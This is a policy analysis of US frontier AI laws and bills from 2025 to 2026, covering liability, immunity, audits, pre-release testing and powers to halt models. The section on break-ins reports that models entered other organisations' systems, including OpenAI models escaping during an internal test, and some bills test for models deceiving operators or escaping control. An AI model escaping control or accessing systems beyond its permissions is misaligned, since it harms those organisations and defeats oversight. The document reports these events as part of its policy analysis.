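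SB 53's penalty clause, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), does not list causing a catastrophe as a violation. If Larkfield had kept every promise and filed every report, it would owe the state nothing under SB 53, even if its model helped someone kill a thousand people.

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate against them. They can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). This is the only private right to sue that SB 53 creates, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it.

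California helped people harmed by AI slightly through a different law, AB 316, enacted on 13 October 2025 (BillSponsor, *California Assembly Bill 316*, 2025). A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company keeps its other defences, and a victim still needs a claim under existing law (CalMatters, *AB 316*).

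### The case for lawsuits

Some opponents of licensing prefer liability because it gives developers a reason to prevent accidents without making them ask permission. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who had criticised the governor's experts for neglecting liability, has developed this idea furthest. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, should be the main way to govern frontier AI because it directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until officials had proper rules.

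*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, identifies two faults in current tort law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. Proving negligence is hard when nobody knows how to make a model safe. A developer might take every precaution known to the industry and still release a very dangerous model, and a victim would struggle to name anything the developer should have done differently.

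In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI much like the few unusually dangerous activities that American law already subjects to strict liability. Under that rule, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, for example, has to compensate an injured neighbour even after taking reasonable precautions. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

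### When the developer can't pay

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. If a safeguard that would remove the risk costs $50 million, it is well worth buying for society, but the developer would expect to lose $40 million by buying it.

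Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because a bankrupt company can't pay more under a stricter rule. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. If the developer had to buy another $20 billion of coverage, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $20 million. The developer's total expected cost would then be $30 million, still too little to justify the safeguard.

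Victims also have to prove that the model caused their injuries. A terrorist might have consulted Larkfield's model, a rival's model and several textbooks, and Larkfield would argue that the attack would have happened without its model. If the victims of the $100 billion disaster had an even chance of winning, the uninsured developer's expected payment would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

Courts could not award damages after the largest disasters, such as human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate, so he proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that its developer can afford to compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe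 that the same conduct might have caused.

In the example, the developer expects to pay $90 million less than the damage it risks. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident. Punitive damages of $9 billion after that accident would make up the difference, since 0.01 × $9 billion is $90 million. The developer could just about afford them, and it would have good reason to buy the $50 million safeguard.

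Courts would find such an award very hard to justify under current law, because the punitive damages would be 180 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

The plan could also encourage the wrong precautions. If the developer could prevent only the small accident for $1 million, it would save more than $90 million in expected payments without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepted this point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That correction is sensible, but a jury would need much the same knowledge as a licensing office to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and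 how a particular safeguard would change it.

### Bills to make suing easier

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create the right to sue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Around that time, Hawley and Blumenthal were also proposing federal clearance for advanced models, so Hawley evidently didn't regard liability as a replacement for approval.

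Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, a victim could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer would have to pay for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. The victim would still have to prove the defect, which Weil's dynamite rule would not require. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to take these rights away.

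The bill partly addresses developer bankruptcy by letting a victim sue the company that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. That would help someone injured by a foreign chatbot, but hardly any deployer could pay for a $100 billion disaster either.

The bill covers AI systems of every size, though its sponsors were thinking mainly of children. Durbin previewed it at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Libertarians who disliked licensing also opposed this bill. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted it would set back American AI and the economy. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

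Rhode Island's bill was closer to Weil's ideas, and Weil has worked with legislators there, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The bill's sponsors, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson, wanted to help people hurt when an AI system does something "that the user never intended", as Gu told What's Up Newp (2025). The bill would make the developer strictly liable to injured people who were not using the system.

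Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to cut costs, and it defrauds a supplier. Fraud requires intent, which would normally be hard to prove against software. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would have let courts presume the necessary state of mind, and stopped developers from objecting that AI systems can't have one. The bill was milder than most strict liability, because a developer could escape liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. It dealt with accidents, so it would probably not have covered a terrorist who deliberately used Larkfield's model to make a pathogen.

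The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) complained that a model's original developer has little knowledge of, or control over, how others use it. Representatives reintroduced the bill in February 2026 as *H 8052* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade group TechNet, argued that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety and that a negligence standard would be better.

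TechNet's argument about incentives is weak. A developer that has to pay for every accident saves money by preventing one, as long as it could have afforded the damages. TechNet's preference for negligence is also only a small concession, since people can already sue for negligence. In 2025, committees in both chambers held the bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025). The 2026 version went to the House Judiciary Committee.

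### Bills that offered immunity

Other legislators proposed to protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information or passed an assessment. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal RISE Act on 12 June 2025. It covered mistakes that AI products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. Under the bill, if a doctor relied on an AI system that recommended the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer.

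To earn this immunity under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and warn professionals about its known failures. In one respect this goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require companies to publish such instructions. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the immunity. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that this was "blanket immunity". She was right, because it would not apply to claims by members of the public who used a chatbot or by a terrorist's victims. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists no progress beyond the bill's introduction.

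#### California's private certifiers

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered developers broader protection from liability. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers would not have needed a certificate to release a model, but having one would have given them a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

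The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Both the state Chamber of Commerce and the lawyers who represent injured consumers opposed the bill.

The immunity then shrank with each revision, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In May 2025, senators replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. The presumption protected developers much less, since a victim suing for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. The bill stalled later that month, and McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according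 to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

An earlier version of the bill would have let a certificate defeat a lawsuit. The enacted law requires a state agency to set criteria for independent assessors by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. An audit that meets the agreed standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury can consider it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the committee added this rule in July.

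#### The Illinois shield

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability in the cases that most worried supporters of licensing. It covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would have been immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

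Under this bill, a careless developer could still be sued if its model killed 50 people, but not if it killed 500. In the earlier example, the developer's expected payment for the $100 billion disaster would fall from $10 million to nothing, unless it had been reckless.

OpenAI supported the bill. A Wired report, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), described this as a shift from opposing liability bills to promoting a liability shield. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil told Munis that its approach was "pretty indefensible". The experts Munis consulted thought the bill was unlikely to pass. It was still in committee that April, and in May Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which resembles California's law but adds yearly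 audits.

### A published framework in court

Transparency laws can still affect who wins a lawsuit. Before SB 53 passed, Transformer pointed out that judges and juries could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Suppose again that Larkfield skips the test by outside biologists that its framework promised. This time someone uses the model to start an outbreak, and a victim's family sues for negligence. The framework helps the family show that Larkfield foresaw this kind of attack and knew of a precaution against it. If rival companies promise and run the same test, the family can argue that any careful developer would have run it. They still have to prove that the test would have exposed a weakness and that fixing it would have prevented the outbreak.

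A broken promise does not automatically make Larkfield negligent, because a company can promise more than reasonable care requires. But SB 53 also makes breaking the promise illegal. Under California's Evidence Code, a court can presume that someone who broke a statute was negligent if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The family could argue that SB 53 is such a statute, citing its finding, in AGORA's copy of the text, that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

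Larkfield would reply that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties and that Senator Scott Wiener's office had said the bill imposed no new liability for harm. A judge could agree that the family has no right to sue under SB 53 and still let the jury treat the broken promise as evidence of ordinary negligence.

Larkfield wouldn't necessarily win by keeping its promises, either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Tugs did not generally carry radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A jury could reach the same conclusion about a safeguard that every AI developer had left out of its framework.

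The AI LEAD Act would strengthen some of this evidence. A product that violated an applicable safety statute would count as defective with respect to the risks the statute addressed, though compliance would not rule out a defect. SB 53 mostly regulates what developers do and publish, so a court would have to decide whether it counted as an applicable safety statute. If it did, Larkfield's skipped test could cost the company far more in damages than the $1 million the state can collect, which would give its lawyers another reason to keep the next framework vague.

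## Where did approval powers survive or return?

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. But between September 2025 and October 2026, senators, House members, the White House and Anthropic each proposed a way for the government to examine powerful models before release, or to stop them. Most of these proposals let the developer decide whether to release. A Senate bill comes closest to pre-approval, but it gives officials no clear power to refuse.

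### A compulsory test with no pass mark

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had proposed licences, introduced a different plan on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over anything the department requested, such as code, training data or weights. The tests would measure the likelihood of dangers such as a system escaping control, deceiving its operators or being used as a weapon by a foreign enemy.

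Nobody could deploy such a system without complying with these two duties. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas California can collect at most $1 million in total for a single violation of SB 53. Larkfield, which takes in about $2.2 million a day, could not ignore a daily fine of that size for long.

The bill sets no minimum test score for models and doesn't expressly let the department reject one. If the department's tests confirmed that Larkfield's model helps people make pathogens more infectious, Larkfield would get a formal report on the danger but could still release the model.

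It is less clear whether Larkfield would have to wait for the results, because the bill doesn't define taking part. If joining the programme and answering requests is enough, Larkfield could release its model even if the department did nothing. If taking part means finishing the tests, a slow department could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. The bill would then impose the delay of pre-approval without the power to reject dangerous models that is supposed to justify it. Delay is a real possibility because the bill provides no new money.

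Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. The description is fair because the duties are compulsory and the fines are large, but the prediction is overstated. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, which could include nationalisation. But Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these proposals, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

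Congress has not come close to passing the first bill. In June 2026, the bill tracker LegisLetter's page *S. 2938* still listed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate commerce committee.

### Thirty days with a model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that asks developers to let the government examine some models early. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models the order covers, using classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work.

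A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public might have to wait longer.

Every step is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Larkfield could decline to take part, release the model after an alarming result, or go ahead if officials never replied, and a court would have nothing to enforce. Larkfield's model might not be covered at all, because the classified tests measure cyber capabilities and a model can be dangerously good at biology but weak at hacking.

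The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless points out that the order, though formally voluntary, sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. If a later Congress wanted to make these reviews compulsory, the tests and staff would already be in place.

Critics of licensing would recognise the weaknesses in this process. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These suggestions are sensible, though a developer that distrusts the NSA's judgement can currently withdraw.

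The administration finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). A White House official confirmed this but did not disclose the framework's contents.

### Licences for the checkers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would license the organisations that check AI developers instead of the developers or their models. It is the most detailed federal plan since the Center for AI Policy's model legislation.

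A developer's duties would increase with its size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that, over three years, had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue would need a published framework and a yearly independent audit. Only developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier. Larkfield, which spent $150 million on computing power for its model, would probably have only the lightest duties.

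An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, while a verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers after approving their methods and confirming that they were independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

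Suppose Larkfield grew large enough to need a verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months, but its reports would not have to coincide with Larkfield's releases, so Larkfield could release a new model between reports. If the verifier found the safeguards against pathogen misuse inadequate, it would tell Larkfield and the Commerce Department at the same time. Larkfield would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate.

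Larkfield could keep the model on the market throughout. The bill penalizes developers for denying the verifier access or failing to answer its report, but not for rejecting its recommendations. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 was much stricter, because it would have required developers to obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

The standard that verifiers would apply is also easier to meet than it sounds. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, which a $50 million safeguard would prevent. If the model promised $1 billion in benefits, the bill, read literally, would let it pass without the safeguard, even though the safeguard would cost half as much as the $100 million in expected damage it would prevent.

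Fathom, the group behind California's SB 813, praised this bill for letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods while allowing the government to remove those whose work fails. Fathom had hoped to become a certifier under SB 813, so it may have an interest in the market this bill would create. The threat of losing a licence would have to be the main thing keeping verifiers honest, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct.

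Officials would have more direct influence through regulation. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, whereas California lets each developer decide how strict its own should be. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, developers who broke the transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue for these fines too. A court could also order a developer to comply. Early drafts of SB 1047 gave the Frontier Model Division much the same indirect power over models.

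The bill would also override state law, as some in Congress had tried to do in 2025. States could no longer enforce their own rules on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. They would keep their child safety laws and laws that apply to everyone. The override covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification or approval to release a model, so no state could revive SB 1047's certificate.

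By early September the bill was still with the two House committees that had received it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had three sponsors from each party. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois has made outside checks compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests".

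The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's law but requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditors don't need a licence, but they must have demonstrated competence, have access to staff who understand frontier model safety, and have no financial interest in the developer.

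An auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the requirement that it follow its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor could not keep Larkfield's model off the market. But if it found that Larkfield had skipped a promised pathogen test, the public would learn about it, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

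One sentence of the Illinois law looks more like a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. New York and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules. The Illinois rule is not pre-approval, for the same reason that New York's is not.

### Powers to stop a model

#### The Commerce Secretary

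The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, the model's release or its use inside the company, if any of these presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power has little to do with verifiers and would cover every frontier developer, including Larkfield.

The word "imminent" is less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." Its definition of catastrophic risk is much the same as California's. Read literally, a present risk counts even if the disaster itself is far off. Larkfield's model might therefore qualify on the day its test results came back, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

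The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual warning if the danger was too urgent. Larkfield would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that there was enough evidence. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as long as the danger remained. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

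Larkfield could release the model if the Secretary did nothing, so this is a veto rather than pre-approval. It is broader than the veto in Senator Romney's 2024 bill, which did not cover training or purely internal use.

It would also raise a more serious prior-restraint problem than anything in the state laws. The FRONTIER Act has the tight deadlines that courts look for in permit schemes, but no judge could review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Larkfield could still go to court at once to argue that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could review a final order and set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful.

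The provision would give developers one protection. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

#### The kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the day the FRONTIER Act reached the House. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This would restore a duty that SB 1047 contained and SB 53 left out.

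A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company would not need the department's approval beforehand, and could keep running its model unless it received an order. A company that disagreed with an order would presumably have to ask a court to lift it.

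#### Anthropic's draft

A draft federal bill by Anthropic would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic had been circulating the draft privately in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

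The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing an order. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge can hardly decide whether a catastrophe is imminent without considering its victims.

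The delay is a bigger problem. If Larkfield planned to post its weights online on Friday, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary forbid it on Thursday. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare a case and win it before Friday. If it won a day late, no order could recall the copies.

Anthropic had some reason to want officials to get a court order before halting a model. Hashim thinks the draft plainly comes from a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. An official with the power to halt a model could use that power against a company he disliked. Critics raised the same objection to the Center for AI Policy's permits. But a bill could also prevent abuse by letting officials act first and making them justify the order to a judge within days. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft does this.

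Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluations too, but evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome checks. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and, according to Hashim, prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a dangerous model would probably be harder to stop than under existing law. But Hashim found improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including rules for company security and for AI systems that automate AI research.

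After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Which measures count as pre-approval?

| Measure | Who decides whether a model comes out? | When can the government or a checker step in? | If the government does nothing | Pre-approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer, after taking part in federal tests | Before deployment | Unclear | Only if developers must wait for the results |
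| Order of 2 June 2026 | The developer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Release goes ahead | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary forbids it | At any time, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead | No, a veto |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | At a yearly audit from 2028 | Release goes ahead | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | In certain emergencies | Model stays in use | No, a power to shut down |
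| Anthropic's draft | The developer, unless a federal court forbids it | When the Commerce Department can prove an imminent risk | Release goes ahead | No |

The only true licence in the table is the one the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to hold. It would affect developers indirectly, because the very largest would have to hire a licensed firm to meet their duties. In case there are too few licensed firms, the bill would delay this requirement until a year after the first verifier with room for a client gets its licence.

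### What the break-ins changed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. Press reports tie the kill switch bill directly to the OpenAI incident (for example, TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026, and Stan's *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). The disclosures do not necessarily explain the other proposals.

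Most of the others came too early to have the same explanation. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, and Trump signed his order at the start of June. Hashim also dates the first public draft of the FRONTIER Act to June, when he thinks AI safety was much less prominent in politics. The June order's focus on cyber capabilities suggests officials were already worried about models that could hack. The break-ins drew more attention to these plans and made weaker ones harder to defend, as Anthropic found in October.

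The Hugging Face incident is also a weak argument for requiring approval before release. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's bar on deployment and the June order's 30-day period both concern models intended for outside users. Only a rule that covers development or internal use could have applied, and the FRONTIER Act has several. Its incident reports would also have helped, because the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the laws in California, New York and Illinois count one only if it causes death or injury.

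A kill switch might not have helped in time. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test only after it was over, so officials would not have known which company to call.

### How opponents responded

The Trump administration made the most important change of position. It revoked President Biden's reporting order on its first day in January 2025, then 17 months later asked to see models before their release. Developers can refuse this request, whereas Biden's order compelled them to report their test results, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) goes too far in describing the change as a full circle. Trump's order does go further than Biden's in one respect, because it seeks access to the model itself.

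The administration changed its position reluctantly. It planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

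Accounts of that draft differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes its 90-day testing as mandatory and reports weeks of conflict inside the White House over how aggressively to regulate. BGR compared the two versions and found only two notable differences, the shorter period and a role for the Commerce Secretary. A switch from mandatory to voluntary testing would have been more notable than either, so testing was probably voluntary in the draft too.

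The administration therefore stopped opposing government testing before release but still opposed licensing, which the order explicitly disclaims. Obernolte also defended the FRONTIER Act in the language that critics of licensing had used. In The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, he says that the rules must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". His bill would nonetheless let a cabinet secretary halt a model's development.

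OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it asked in August for a stronger SB 53. Anthropic changed less than its critics suggested. Its 2026 draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent catastrophe, one of the few grounds for early action it had already accepted in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. But by October 2026 the main bill in Congress went further, and critics complained that Anthropic was protecting itself with a position that had earlier placed it among the more cooperative companies.

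## Who pressed for the changes, and what did they get?

Opponents of SB 1047 and later bills got many of the changes they asked for, but not necessarily because they asked. Different groups often requested the same change, legislators had their own reasons, and two governors could veto the bills.

### What each group wanted

Venture investors opposed SB 1047 most loudly. Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued in an August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener that the bill was vague and would burden start-ups. The firm also called the bill unconstitutional, arguing that it interfered with interstate commerce and could apply to developers with no connection to California. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*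 (2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce led the trade associations. Opposition reached well beyond companies that might train a frontier model. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association among the registered opponents.

AI companies were divided over SB 1047. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and Google warned that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended. Fei-Fei Li and other defenders of open models objected mainly to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

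Eight House Democrats from California raised concerns about the bill with Governor Newsom on 15 August 2024. Four days later two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to the Assembly's speaker asking that it not be passed. In that letter, the House Science Committee Democrats argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a restrictive law and that California should defer to Congress. But they supported the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, and praised the new duty to publish safety protocols. A year later, these three measures were the main parts of SB 53.

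Some civil-society groups thought SB 1047 had become too weak. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), the founders of the non-profit Transparency Coalition, complained that the technology lobby had weakened the bill. They wanted the state to be able to punish negligent developers before a disaster.

Lobbying against SB 53 in 2025 was quieter. Transformer reported that companies mostly complained privately to Wiener's office about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

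### Requests and results

| Who asked, and when | Request | What happened next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's coalition, spring 2024 | Don't make developers judge a model before training it | Committee abolished the exemption in June and gave every covered developer the full duties | Partly granted |
| Open-model developers, spring 2024 | No duty to shut down copies they don't control | Legislators narrowed the duty in June and again in August | Granted |
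| Anthropic, 23 July 2024 | No detailed test plans before training | From August, developers had to record tests before release instead | Granted |
| Anthropic, 23 July 2024 | Limit whistleblower rules to employees and to breaches of the safety protocol | August text eased some paperwork for contractors | Mostly refused |
| Anthropic, 23 July, and Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August 2024 | Remove the threat of perjury charges | Wiener removed it on 15 August | Granted |
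| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August 2024 | Curb officials' power to widen the law | Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division, but another agency could still change the compute threshold | Partly granted |
| House Democrats, 19 August 2024 | Leave the subject to Congress | Both houses passed the bill; Newsom vetoed it | Refused by legislators |
| Transparency Coalition, 23 August 2024 | Restore penalties before harm | No change | Refused |
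| NetChoice, June 2025 | Veto the RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December, on condition that legislators rewrite it | Partly granted |
| OpenAI, 11 August 2025 | Accept European or federal commitments in place of SB 53 | State may accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reports only | Mostly refused |
| Trade groups, summer 2025 | Less paperwork, more secrecy and fewer local rules in SB 53 | September text dropped audits, made internal risk reports confidential and barred local rules on frontier models | Mostly granted |

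As the first row shows, the Chamber won its argument but got a stricter bill. It persuaded the committee that the exemption made no sense, and the committee removed it, so that nobody was exempt. At the same hearing, the committee added the auditor's certificate, the strictest rule in any draft. It described the bill's requirements as "not onerous" and approved the bill by 8 votes to 0.

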